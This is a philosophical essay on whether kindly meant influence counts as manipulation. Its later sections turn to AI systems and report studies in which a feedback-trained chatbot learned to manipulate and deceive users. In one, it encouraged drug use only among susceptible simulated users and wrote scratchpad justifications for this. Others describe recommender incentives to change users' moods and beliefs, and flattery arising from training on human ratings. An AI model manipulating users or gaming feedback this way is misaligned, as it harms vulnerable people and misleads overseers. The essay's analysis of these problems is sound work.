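Klenk's more specific answer is that manipulators don't care whether their method shows people any reasons. His 2021 article *Online manipulation* starts from cases in which nobody hides anything. In one, from Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he tells her repeatedly that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks it should. She cancels the trip. In another, from Gorin, someone openly keeps offering drinks to a rival for promotion, who is a recovering alcoholic, and talking about the pleasures of drinking until she relapses.

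Mike means well, and since he thinks the guilt is appropriate, Noggle's 1996 test would clear him. Klenk counts him as a manipulator.

Klenk also argues against the hidden-influence view without relying on our reactions to these cases. If manipulation had to be hidden, seeing through an influence would stop it from being manipulation. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride by asking her to imagine what her colleagues will think when they see her in the car. Whether he manipulates her would depend on whether she notices what he is doing, but Klenk thinks it should depend on what the salesman does. He also worries that the view would make victims seem partly at fault for not noticing, and would lead governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

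This argument is weaker than the examples. A poisoning can fail because the victim notices the taste, but nobody concludes that victims are at fault or that poisoners need no restraining. A defender of the hidden-influence view could say that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed, but can't say the same of Janice's father, because she sees what he is doing and gives in anyway.

### The definition, clause by clause

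According to Klenk, someone acts manipulatively if and only if two conditions hold:

1. They aim for another person to do, think or feel something, by means of some method.
2. They disregard whether that method reveals to the person whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The first condition excludes accidental influence but covers almost any attempt to influence someone. It doesn't require the influencer to want the person to make a mistake.

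The second condition matters most. It requires the manipulator to disregard reasons, which is different from hiding them. Klenk's manipulator chooses a method for its results, and would have chosen it even if it had shown the other person no reason at all. The manipulator need not think this consciously, so the definition can cover Joan.

Whether an influence is manipulation depends on whether the influencer cares about revealing reasons, not on whether reasons exist. The car salesman may be certain that the car is right for the buyer and still not care whether his pitch helps her see why. Revealing a reason doesn't require an argument. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk includes anything that makes people more likely to act on reasons because they recognise them, such as a picture or a display of emotion. Health officials are not manipulating anyone if they choose photographs of diseased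 lungs because the images help people grasp the danger of smoking. But they are manipulating people if they choose the photographs only because they did best in a trial, and would have used pictures of kittens if those had done better.

Klenk compares manipulation to bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talking without caring whether what you say is true. Noggle's test gave no clear answer about the manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it, if the manager had never thought about why this works. On Klenk's definition, this is manipulation if the manager wanted the pupils to eat salad and didn't care whether the display showed them any reason to.

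Mike's case is less clear than Klenk suggests. If he mentions his fear because he thinks Janice should take it into account, he is showing her what he regards as a reason. But after she has heard it several times, she learns nothing new from hearing it again, and by Sunday evening he is probably relying on guilt.

Klenk applies the definition to Headspace, a meditation app that sends users messages called "Mindful Moments". He suggests asking whether the designers would have chosen these messages even if the messages revealed no reasons to be mindful. By his own definition, a "yes" points to manipulation, because it means the designers wanted people to use the app more and didn't care how. (His article treats "no" as the answer that points to manipulation, which seems to be a slip.) The question is about the designers. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* argues that people can be victims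 of manipulation by technology whether or not the technology has intentions of its own.

### Too many manipulators

Klenk accepts that his definition makes much of commerce manipulative, because sellers rarely aim to show buyers their reasons. Cohen objects that a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder would meet one of Gorin's conditions for manipulation. The pat seems to meet Klenk's conditions too, since hardly anyone gives one to reveal a reason for feeling better.

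Klenk replies that manipulation isn't bad in itself. On this view, an influence either is manipulation or isn't, but how wrong it is depends on whether people in that situation should be persuading each other instead. Lovers and the parents of small children may often manipulate without doing anything wrong. The view is consistent, but it makes the label "manipulation" less useful, as Fischer's neutral definition did.

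The definition also covers people who give good reasons without caring whether the reasons are good. In Klenk's example, a politician argues for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it, and she manipulates voters because she chose her arguments for their effect. Yet Klenk also says that a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine need not be manipulating the people who read it, even if the marketer doesn't care about them.

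These verdicts are consistent only if the marketer at least cares that the poster informs people. If he would have been just as happy with a photograph of a smiling actor, he is in the same position as the politician, and we would have to say he acted manipulatively towards people who learned something useful from an accurate poster. It seems more natural to say that they have nothing to complain about, but have reason not to trust his next poster. Klenk can partly agree, because he defines only acting manipulatively and leaves open what makes someone a victim of manipulation.

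In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk adds a condition to handle a related problem. Suppose you could influence Mr Spock, the logical character from *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs. Every method open to you would reveal reasons, so you could never be careless in Klenk's sense, but Klenk thinks you could still manipulate Spock. He therefore also requires that the chosen method would in fact reveal reasons, and he counts failing either this requirement or the original one as manipulation.

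This doesn't seem to help, because a proof sent for selfish purposes would meet the new requirement as well. Taken literally, the addition also counts a doctor as a manipulator if she takes great trouble to explain a treatment but only confuses the patient. The 2021 definition seems better without it.

### Caring about people and caring whether they see why

The most important part of Klenk's account for kind influencers is the difference between caring about the outcome and caring about the process. He says people seem manipulative if they care only about the outcome, but not if they care only about the process.

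A woman who loves her elderly father might use whatever method gets him to take his heart pills. Some mornings she tells him what they are for. On others she makes him feel guilty or says the doctor is coming at noon to check. His pharmacist barely knows him but always explains what each pill does, because she thinks people should know what they are taking. On Klenk's account, the daughter acts manipulatively and the pharmacist doesn't. Even when the daughter explains the pills, she acts manipulatively if she chose to explain only because he seemed to be in the mood for it.

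That last result is as hard to accept as the one about the poster, but the rest seems right. Her father has good reason to take the pills, and she knows it. She wants him to do what he has reason to do, but doesn't mind whether he does it for that reason. Klenk says the same about parents, who often don't explain because a small child wouldn't understand, and about officials who arrange choices for people's own good and don't explain because another method works better.

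However, being willing to manipulate someone as a last resort doesn't make everything you say to them manipulative. Almost anyone would lie to save a sister's life if honesty failed. The father in the Lotus Sutra began by warning his children about the fire, presumably so that they would see why they had to leave. The story about the carts was careless in a way the warning wasn't, since he chose it to get them out and it told them nothing about the danger. Klenk could still say that the father was right to tell it, and that manipulating children becomes less acceptable as they grow old enough to understand reasons.

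The worried brother also cared only that his sister stayed, so his lie about the ice is manipulation on this test, as it was on Noggle's. The therapist who conditions a drinker is harder to classify. Conditioning doesn't teach him anything, but it may remove a craving that stops him from acting on reasons he already recognises, and Klenk's broad notion of revealing reasons seems to allow for this. If she chose conditioning for that reason, it isn't manipulation on this test, but it is if she would have conditioned him to stop drinking whatever he thought about it, even if it does him a lot of good.

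On Klenk's account, a good aim can keep an influence from being manipulation only if it includes wanting the person to see the reasons for what they are being led to do or believe. Many kind people do want this, but it tends to be the first thing they give up when they are tired or frightened.

### Doing without a definition

Felicia Ackerman doubts that any single condition could settle such cases. In a 1995 article she lists features that have something to do with manipulation, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses, but says that none of them is sufficient or even necessary. She calls this "combinatorial vagueness", a term she takes from the philosopher William Alston, meaning that many conditions bear on whether the word applies, but nobody can say precisely which combinations are enough.

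A word can be useful without having sharp boundaries. Jongepier and Klenk borrow a comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though nobody can say exactly how small a mountain can be. They also argue that if manipulative acts have no feature in common, no single moral reason counts against all of them. Sulking to get your way might always be bad and comforting a friend might be fine, even if both are manipulation.

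Cohen reaches a similar view by finding counterexamples to other people's definitions, and several of the manipulators in them are kind. In *An Elusive Concept*, Michael wants to give Rachel the excellent advice to stop looking for a job and take a master's degree. He plans to do the same, but he has noticed that Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does. So he gives her the advice in a flat voice to keep her from guessing his plans. He gives her good reasons and has no ulterior motive, but Cohen still thinks he is acting manipulatively.

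In another case, a friend keeps wavering over a decision, although it is obvious which option she will eventually choose and that it is best for her. You worry that the option will disappear, so you rush and prod her until she is sweating and shouts that she will take it. Cohen calls this manipulation too, and points out that she hasn't made a mistake.

Cohen also describes lies and bad reasons that aren't manipulative. A grumpy man tells a passer-by that he doesn't know the way to the market, because the truth might lead to a conversation. He deceives him but doesn't try to steer the passer-by's thinking. A teacher may give beginners an inaccurate explanation because they need it to understand the accurate one later. Cohen doesn't count this as manipulation if we look at their learning as a whole.

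Cohen (2025) argues in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* that the manipulative cases are alike in that we see them as being like operating a machine. He thinks argument and other kinds of influence are too entangled for us to define manipulation by the absence of argument. As the details of an influence change, at some point we start to perceive it as manipulation. Michael treats Rachel's contrariness much as one treats a car that stalls in second gear, which may be why his kindness doesn't quite clear him of manipulation.

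### A kind aim among ten signs

In another chapter of the same book, *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, Cohen lists ten criteria, none of them necessary. The more of them an influence meets, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation. Four concern how the influence works: whether it gets into the person's head, exploits a psychological vulnerability, bypasses or subverts rational control, and lacks transparency. Four concern the influencer: the kind of intention, its intensity, whether the influence is for the influencer's own sake, and whether it makes the person a pawn in a grand plan. The other two are the effect on the person and how little we would expect such influence in the situation.

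The criterion about the influencer's own sake depends most directly on the final aim. The brother who wants a babysitter meets it, but the worried brother doesn't. The worried brother may also be less inclined to treat his sister as a pawn. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the intention Cohen has in mind is to influence someone as one would operate a mechanism. A person can have that intention out of love. Intensity might even count against the worried brother, since he is probably more determined than someone who could ring another babysitter.

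The encyclopedia describes the relevant effects as unwanted, which need not mean harmful. The sister might be safer in the spare room and still not want to be there. If she is glad to stay, the case looks a little less like manipulation, but the brother has still told her something false and hidden that he made it up. A kind aim therefore weakens one or two of the signs. That might be enough to keep a borderline case, such as a host flattering a shy guest, from counting as manipulation. It would matter much less for an influence that strongly resembles manipulation in every other way.

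In an example of Cohen's, David hopes that Dina will come to a party and bring a friend of hers whom he likes, so he tells Dina, truthfully, that she could make useful contacts there. Cohen thinks David is manipulating her if he brought up the party himself, knowing that she is interested in him, but not if she had asked him whether she should go, even though he has an ulterior motive then too. How much a selfish aim matters therefore depends on the conversation, and presumably the same is true of a kind aim.

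This seems closer to how people use the word than any of the strict definitions, but it gives little help in judging a disputed case. If manipulation is partly a matter of how we perceive an influence, people who like the influencer may see care where others see manipulation. Cohen regards some disagreement about examples as legitimate. Going through the ten criteria one at a time would be more useful in such a dispute, since people who disagree about the label may still agree that the brother hid something and that his sister didn't want to stay.

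### Whether the label matters

Sophie Gibert would say that the two sides don't need to agree on a label. In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), she writes that most philosophers think we can explain what makes manipulation wrong without mentioning any other wrong. She argues instead for a "Reductive View", on which the wrong of manipulation is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights".

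She supports it with cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse but, she thinks, does nothing even pro tanto wrong. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe until he takes foolish risks. A saleswoman shows a customer suits first so the ties seem cheap. A negotiator gets a hostage-taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity.

If Gibert is right, the morality of the worried brother's lie depends on whether his sister had a right to the truth about the roads, not on whether the lie was manipulation. Even if she had that right, his concern for her might justify infringing it.

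Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that the examples don't show this. Many people do object to tricks in sales and sport, and where we accept them, it may be because the players' conventions allow them. The negotiator owes the hostage-taker no apology, but the police who lock him up don't owe him one either, even though locking people up is normally wrong.

Parmer also thinks Gibert has to explain why so many people believe they are complaining when they say someone manipulated them. Gibert discusses Molly, who wants to go out with Tom and tells him, truthfully, that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom isn't tall, and Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of such rights, and it would be hard to devise one that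 forbids misleading people but allows manipulating them.

Gibert's approach works best for kind lies, because the right they infringe is easy to name. It is harder to apply to kind pressure. Janice's father told her the truth about his fears, as he had a right to do, and she was free to go to New York. If she still thinks he wronged her by going on about them all weekend, it isn't obvious what right she could appeal to, and "manipulation" may be the best word for what he did.

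## Finding the aim of an AI system

Janice could ask her father why he went on about New York all weekend. She might not believe everything he said, but she would know whose aim they were discussing. This is less clear with an AI system. Suppose a company sells an AI guide, an app that sends people messages to help them drink less. Someone who asks what the app is aiming at could mean four different things:

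- The maker's stated purpose is what the company says the app should do, here to weaken cravings for alcohol.
- The maker's commercial interest is whatever brings the company money, such as renewed subscriptions.
- The training objective is the measured quantity that engineers adjust the system to increase, such as how many users report feeling calmer after a session.
- The apparent goal is the result that the trained system's behaviour seems to serve when somebody tests it.

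"The app means well" can be true in one of these four senses and false in another. Any of the four could be the final aim. The immediate aim of a particular message may not be written down anywhere.

### Where to look

The stated purpose is the easiest to find, but Graff points out that companies tightly control their official statements, which makes those statements doubtful evidence about manipulation. Even a sincere purpose may not describe what the system does. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on a short-video platform that ran a campaign against unhealthy late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked videos of celebrities telling viewers to rest higher than it otherwise would have. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among users in the campaign, and overall use was still higher weeks after the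 campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. These users' response to the reminders revealed this, and the recommender then showed them more. Nothing suggests the campaign was insincere. But the recommender was still learning from what people watched, and a video that held their attention presumably counted as a success even if it told them to go to bed.

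To find the commercial interest, we can ask what the company gets paid for. Parmer discusses the language app Duolingo in a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, a 2022 collection edited by Jongepier and Klenk. Duolingo once made money by selling its users' translation exercises to clients such as CNN and BuzzFeed. This gave it a reason to teach well, since users who learned nothing would have translated poorly. But Parmer thinks its more enduring purpose is ever-growing engagement that it can turn into money, which it pursues by offering a good course that never ends. The company behind the craving app would be in a similar position. The app has to work well enough for people to recommend it, but a customer who has lost all interest in alcohol has little reason to renew.

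A company's commercial interest is little evidence of how it influences people, since a bakery can also want more revenue without manipulating anyone. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen argue that Google has a manipulative state of mind, citing its advice to app makers on maximising revenue. Graff replies that the advice doesn't specify what kind of influence the app makers should use.

Companies sometimes publish their training objectives. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system used at Pinterest that rewards recommendations for leading to deeper sessions and to uses of the site beyond a person's established interests. In tests on live users, these rewards improved measures of engagement and retention. More often, outsiders have to infer the objective from leaked documents, former employees and company statements to the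 US Senate.

People easily confuse the training objective with the commercial interest. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects users' explanations of why ChatGPT flatters them. Some called the flattery a side effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Others thought it was a deliberate business decision to keep them coming back. Both explanations could be partly right, since a company might choose a training method for profit without deciding that its chatbot should flatter anyone.

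### Training on a stand-in

The app's engineers can't observe a craving directly, so they need something they can measure. Suppose they ask users after each session whether they feel calmer, and adjust the system to get more people to say yes. Users will often say yes after a message that helps a craving pass. But a man who has had a terrible day may also say yes after a message telling him he has earned a beer, because permission is calming too.

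Suppose the company counts completed sessions instead. A user who stops opening the app because they no longer crave alcohol looks the same in the data as one who has given up on the app. A system trained to increase this number would do best if users felt a little better after every session but still needed the next one, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how such a gap can arise. They took a small chatbot that already had safety training and repeatedly adjusted it towards replies that earned a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who felt tempted by things like drug use. Some of them approved of replies that encouraged the behaviour, and the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving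 the others sensible advice, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. It identified the susceptible users from background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist.

Another language model played the users, so we can't infer from the experiment how many real people would reward such advice. But it does show how to investigate an apparent goal by varying the user and seeing how the behaviour changes. The encouragement depended on the user's readiness to approve of it, so the chatbot appeared to be pursuing approval rather than recovery. Someone who looked only at typical conversations would probably have missed this, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did.

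### The same incentive from a kind objective

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation by AI along four axes, which are incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase the reward the system receives in training. We can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. Some points in the diagram stand for the system's decisions, some for its rewards, and the rest for whatever else matters in between. A very simple diagram of an engagement recommender might look like this:

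*post shown today → user's state tomorrow → what the user does tomorrow → tomorrow's reward*

The user's state includes moods, beliefs and tastes. If the system's decision can affect its reward by changing the user's state, the system has what researchers call an instrumental control incentive over that state. Suppose watching angry videos today makes people easier to keep online tomorrow. A system trained to increase the total reward over both days then has an incentive to make people angry. If it were trained only on today's response to today's post, the effect on tomorrow would not give it that incentive.

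The length of time over which a system is rewarded therefore matters. Carroll and colleagues say that a recommender can't get anyone addicted in a single step. They note that platforms became interested in long-term measures partly to get away from clickbait, but warn that such measures also create an opportunity for slower manipulation that is harder to detect. Pinterest's objective is long-term, although that doesn't show that the site manipulates anyone.

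Now replace the post with a message from the craving app:

*message sent today → craving tomorrow → calm reported tomorrow → tomorrow's reward*

The diagram has the same shape for both systems because the reward in each depends on what the user does, so changing the user can increase it. The engineers' good intentions don't remove this incentive, and the engineers wouldn't want them to. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't change their beliefs. For this reason, they are wary of proposals to count all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation. They add that a person could ask to be influenced, for example by a recommender that gets them to study more maths.

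The two systems may still differ in which changes to the user earn a reward. If the maths system is rewarded for correct answers in a good exam, confusing the students won't help it. The craving app gets its reward whether people feel calm because the craving has passed or because they have decided to give in to it. Better measurement would fix that problem, but even with perfect measurement, a made-up story about contaminated beer would earn the full reward if it put people off drinking. A good training objective can make it more likely that users benefit, but it doesn't ensure that the system uses honest means.

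Engineers can also try to remove an incentive, for instance by penalising influence heavily. Or they can hide it by training the system on an inaccurate model of the world, in which its outputs don't affect certain parts of the user's state. Either method would defeat the app's purpose if engineers applied it to cravings. Applying it to the user's beliefs about alcohol might discourage the story about the beer, but would also discourage true warnings. Carroll and colleagues say it is hard to decide which parts of a person a system should be free to influence.

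### From incentive to intent

A system may have an incentive and never act on it, perhaps because it had too little data or training to discover that the behaviour increases its reward. The second axis, intent, is meant to identify systems that act on their incentives reliably rather than by chance. On Carroll and colleagues' working definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can interpret what it does as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour will affect some goal. They don't mean to imply that the system has a mind or to excuse its designers.

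There is no agreed way to measure an AI system's aim. Hal Ashton's most basic definition of intent, which draws on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. Foresight is hard to establish in a language model because any expectations it has are hidden in its internal workings. Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggest changing how a system's actions affect the world and seeing whether its behaviour adapts. For example, the engineers could retrain a copy of the craving app with simulated users who don't feel calmer when told they have earned a beer. If the copy stops telling users this, the original probably said it because it led to reports of calm.

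Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs of a model's aim. Williams and colleagues gave their chatbots a hidden scratchpad to reason in. Some of what the chatbots wrote was consistent with deliberate manipulation but, most strikingly, they wrote justifications for whatever the training had rewarded. A kind motive on the scratchpad is therefore weak evidence of a chatbot's aim, much as Joan's belief that she just enjoys giving presents is weak evidence of hers.

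Even a reliable measure of intent in this sense wouldn't be enough to apply Noggle's 1996 test. It might show that the app's aim in telling people they have earned a beer is to get a good report. But the test also depends on whether the app "thinks" they haven't earned one, and it is not obvious that a system trained on reports of calm has any view about that.

Covertness, the third axis, is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They call an influence people know about persuasion if people agree to it and coercion if they don't. That division seems wrong, because Janice knew what her father was doing and didn't welcome it, but he hardly coerced her. Covertness is also hard to measure. Designers may not understand what their system is doing, and asking users whether it changed them may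 prompt them to say yes.

The final aim matters most for the fourth axis, harm, since a maker who means well will usually try to avoid harming people. But Carroll and colleagues accept that some manipulation may be beneficial, so for them a lack of harm doesn't settle whether an influence is manipulation. To measure a recommender's harm, we have to compare its users with how they would have been otherwise, and it is unclear whether the right comparison is random posts, a competitor's app, or no app at all. People's views might also have become more extreme without the recommender, and treating that as the healthy baseline is a value judgment.

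### What newer work measures

In 2023, Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that applied causal influence diagrams to language models, and they described research on measuring the models' incentives and intent as preliminary. Much of the newer work instead measures how much people's beliefs shift. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) presents a benchmark for predicting how people's beliefs change when they talk to chatbots that have been given hidden incentives. It accounts for the morality of the incentive and whether the chatbot personalises its replies. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses belief shift to evaluate an interface that warns people about manipulation as they chat. It defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that is hidden from them, so covert steering towards a kind objective would still be manipulation if the system hid that objective.

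In studies like these, the researchers know the chatbot's aim because they set it, so they can find out how that aim affects people. With a commercial chatbot, we are trying to discover the aim itself. A change of belief doesn't reveal it, since an honest guide and a dishonest salesman might change someone's mind by the same amount.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how much a system may shift people's preferences. It measures a system's influence as the distance between the preferences we would expect people to have under that system and those we would expect under a baseline system, such as one that intervenes very little. One limit caps the total influence over a period, and another caps the influence of any single step. These limits could restrain a recommender that gradually gets people used to shorter and more stimulating videos, without anyone having to show that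 it intended to. But the craving app would also use up its allowance if it succeeded, because it works by changing what people want. The proposal is mainly concerned with large or rapid shifts that leave people worse off, so someone still has to judge whether they are worse off.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users, and studies have found that training a model on whether it convinced people makes it more persuasive. A well-meaning company might do this by training its app on how many users come to agree that they should stop drinking.

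### If the system has no intentions

Even with good measurements, we might deny that software intends anything in the ordinary sense, and it can then be hard to find a person who intended the influence. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), Jessica Pepp and colleagues imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that people will find interesting. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, it shows American users far-right videos calling for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns, which the engineer did not foresee. Some viewers like the videos and others are horrified, but both groups keep watching.

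One reply is that this isn't manipulation. If manipulators must be able to form intentions and software can't, then software is at most a tool. *Online manipulation* explains that such a tool might make someone's manipulation more effective, but couldn't turn an influence into manipulation if no person or group was manipulating anyone. Graff considers whether the intention might belong to the company, its employees or the algorithm. Philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions of their own. Individual employees may not have foreseen the result, even if the company as a whole could have. The claim that an algorithm intends anything is highly controversial. Graff concludes that we should look for what is wrong with such influence without relying on the standard accounts of manipulation.

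Others reply that manipulation doesn't require an intention. But judging an influence only by how it affects people, for instance by whether it bypasses their reasoning, would count too many influences as manipulation. Pepp and colleagues describe Daniel, who gave up drinking after leaving a partner he used to drink with. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his ex, and suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has affected Daniel without engaging his reasoning, but hasn't manipulated him.

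In their chapter *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp and colleagues therefore add that an influence is manipulation only if its tendency to affect people in this way helps explain why it is there. The effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way. But the algorithm shows the videos partly because they tend to keep people watching more than they would rationally choose to.

This condition doesn't mention anyone's final aim. If the craving app tells people that they have earned a beer because this tends to make them report feeling calm, it meets the condition just as the Instagram algorithm does. To manipulate people, the app would also have to influence them in the wrong sort of way, so a message that works by helping them think clearly wouldn't be manipulation, even if the system had learned to send it because it works.

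Graff thinks Pepp and colleagues are moving in the right direction, but objects that it is often impossible to explain why a complex algorithm produced a particular result. The objection is fair when an outsider is looking at one post in a feed. It is weaker when researchers control the feedback, as Williams and colleagues did, because they can see which behaviour appears when users reward it.

Pepp and colleagues also consider using the word "manipulative" more loosely. We say that a crime scene "suggests" a burglary without believing that it is trying to tell us anything, because it can serve as evidence much as a witness does. We might similarly call machines manipulative because it is useful to group their influence with human manipulation, whether or not it strictly qualifies. A bolder option is to revise the concept of manipulation to cover machines, if this would help us identify and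 prevent the influences that worry us.

Sven Nyholm takes a middle position in his chapter of the same collection. Following Baron, he treats manipulativeness as a vice, and he doesn't think any current technology is the kind of agent that can be blamed for a vice. But he thinks technologies can influence people in a manipulation-like way, as when a robot designed to seem in love with its owner plays on the owner's feelings. He also thinks they can belong to teams of humans and machines that manipulate people. Even if the machine does most of the work in such a team, the humans design, monitor and update it and decide whether to keep using it.

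The idea of a team makes it harder for a company to blame its software. But Nyholm says that such teams serve the goals of the humans in them. On that view, the goal of the craving app's team is to help people drink less, even though its software tells some users to have a beer. If we judge the team by its goal, we may overlook what it does to people.

*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* starts instead with the person being influenced. Klenk argues that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. He says there would be just as much wrong with Othello's beliefs if Iago turned out to be a cyborg. On this view, someone who cut down on drinking because an app gave them false information could complain of being manipulated without showing that the app intended anything, provided they were entitled to the truth.

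We can also trace the influence back to a lack of care. In a paper on digital well-being, Klenk argues that some newsfeed algorithms manipulate people because the algorithms do not intend their means of influence to reveal people's reasons to them. But if software has no intentions, the same is true of an app that explains everything clearly. It seems better to ask whether the designers cared how their system would get its results. Graff likewise compares wrongful online influence to negligence. On Graff's account, a company does something pro tanto wrong if its system predictably and avoidably puts people's autonomy at risk, although Graff takes no position on whether to call this manipulation.

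A company that means well can also be negligent. The makers of the craving app may want people to drink less, and may have measured reported calm because they could think of nothing better. But they could read a sample of the messages that users rated most calming, especially those sent to people who drank that evening. If they never do, they have no good answer for a user who asks why the app told him to have a beer.

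## What studies find when the same influence serves different aims

When philosophers disagree about whether a well-meant influence is manipulation, they usually appeal to what seems natural to say about a case. An experiment could test how many people share their reactions. Researchers could tell two groups about a brother who exaggerates to his sister how icy the roads are. They could tell one group that he feared for her life and the other that he wanted a babysitter, then ask both whether he manipulated her.

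Few experiments come close to varying only the motive behind an influence and asking whether it is manipulation. Some ask about manipulation but vary something other than the motive, and others vary the motive but ask about blame. Experiments with AI systems mostly measure how much an influence changes people's beliefs or behaviour, which doesn't settle whether it was manipulation.

### One campaign from two senders

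In the closest study, a master's thesis titled *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, Dekker (2024) showed 100 Dutch people an invented campaign that used social norms to influence their home energy use. Some saw it attributed to the national government and others to an energy supplier. Dekker also varied whether the text gave reasons for the campaign's goal, to test Klenk's idea that manipulators don't care whether they show people any reasons.

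Neither change made a significant difference to how manipulative people found the campaign. On a five-point scale, the average ratings ran from 2.81 for the government without reasons to 3.36 for the supplier without reasons. People did find the campaign more indifferent (3.49 against 3.07) and more covert (2.86 against 2.46) when it gave no reasons.

This is weak evidence that the sender doesn't matter. Each version had only 21 to 28 readers, most of them highly educated, so only a large difference would have shown up. The readers also had to guess the sender's motive, and an energy company asking its customers to use less energy may look public-spirited.

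Dekker also asked people about their views on climate change. More sceptical people saw more trickery and covertness in the same campaign, and thought it did more to bypass their reasoning, but they didn't rate it as significantly more manipulative. People who opposed climate action saw it as less covert, which doesn't fit the idea that people see tricks wherever they dislike the goal. A better test would use one tactic for causes that different political camps favour. It would be especially useful for nudges, the subtle, non-coercive influences that Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler recommend for helping people make better decisions. Disagreement about what counts as manipulative is most apparent with nudges, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

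More than half of the survey's respondents, whichever sender they had seen, agreed that manipulation can be acceptable in some circumstances. Many people can therefore call something manipulation without condemning it, and when they say "it was for her own good," they may only be excusing the manipulation.

Casey, Lynch and colleagues' focus groups accepted the "good lie", which fits this, at least on the surface. But we can't learn from a focus group whether the same people would have been quicker to say "lie" if a carer had told the same falsehood to save time. English also has the familiar phrase "white lie" but no equally familiar phrase for kind manipulation, so someone who wants to defend a well-meaning manipulator may find it easier to avoid the word "manipulation" altogether.

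Other surveys start from people's own experience. *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs* asked 961 people of 46 nationalities to describe an occasion when they suspected that someone had manipulated them without their awareness. This avoids the philosophers' odd cases, but it only collects influences that people already suspected, so a kind influence that worked smoothly and left nobody resentful would seldom appear.

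People can also be too suspicious. Khon, Johnson and Hang (2020), in *Lay Theories of Manipulation*, report five studies suggesting that consumers with a strong wish to make sense of their surroundings see persuasion both where it exists and where it does not. Their claims of manipulation therefore do not prove that anyone influenced them, let alone how.

### The chairman who didn't care

Intention-based tests depend on what an influencer was trying to do, and our judgments about that may depend on whether we approve of the result. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approves a new programme to increase profits. The chairman hears that the programme will also harm the environment in one version, and help it in the other. Both times he replies that he doesn't care about that and just wants to make as much profit as he can.

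Cova's *Intentional action and the frame-of-mind argument* discusses two stories in which a chairman foresees a side effect, harm to the environment in one and help in the other, and is indifferent to it. It reports that 82% of people said he intentionally harmed the environment, but only 23% said he intentionally helped it. This difference, which philosophers call the Knobe effect, therefore seems to come from whether the side effect is good or bad. Knobe's *Intentional action in folk psychology* (2003) reports four experiments which also found that the moral qualities of an action strongly influence whether people call it intentional.

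People may call the harm intentional partly because they assume the chairman secretly wants to do it, but that doesn't explain the whole difference between harming and helping. Guglielmo and Malle tested a version in which the chairman is delighted to help the environment. People thought he wanted to help about as much as the original chairman wanted to harm, but only 56% said he helped intentionally, while 87% said the original chairman harmed intentionally.

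The same thing could happen with kind influence. Suppose a hospital manager sends patients a cheerful leaflet about an operation because she wants them to turn up. She knows it will make them less worried than the risk warrants, and she doesn't care about this either way. If you think of the patients as calmer, she seems to have helped them and you may say she didn't intentionally change how they felt, but if you think of them as misinformed, she seems to have harmed them and you may say she did so intentionally. Her state of mind is the same under either description. Someone who sympathises with her will probably choose the description that makes the influence look less intended.

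Knobe's later explanation of the effect, developed with Pettit, suggests another way this could happen. They think we compare a person's attitude with the one we expect. We expect people to be reluctant to do harm, so the indifferent chairman seems too willing, and we say he harmed the environment intentionally. A manager who was sorry to mislead her patients would be closer to what we expect, so people might say she misled them less intentionally, although she foresaw the result just as clearly.

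Richard Holton's explanation gives a different result. He argues that you break a norm intentionally if you break it knowingly, whereas to follow one intentionally you have to be guided by it. If he is right, a manager who knows she is misleading patients intentionally breaks the norm of honesty, even if she regrets it.

These are guesses about how the effect would carry over, because the chairman's story isn't about manipulation. They also apply mainly to side effects, but the worried brother uses his sister's false belief to keep her off the road. The Knobe effect is a bigger problem in cases like the school cafeteria, where it is unclear whether the pupils' poor reasoning is part of the manager's plan.

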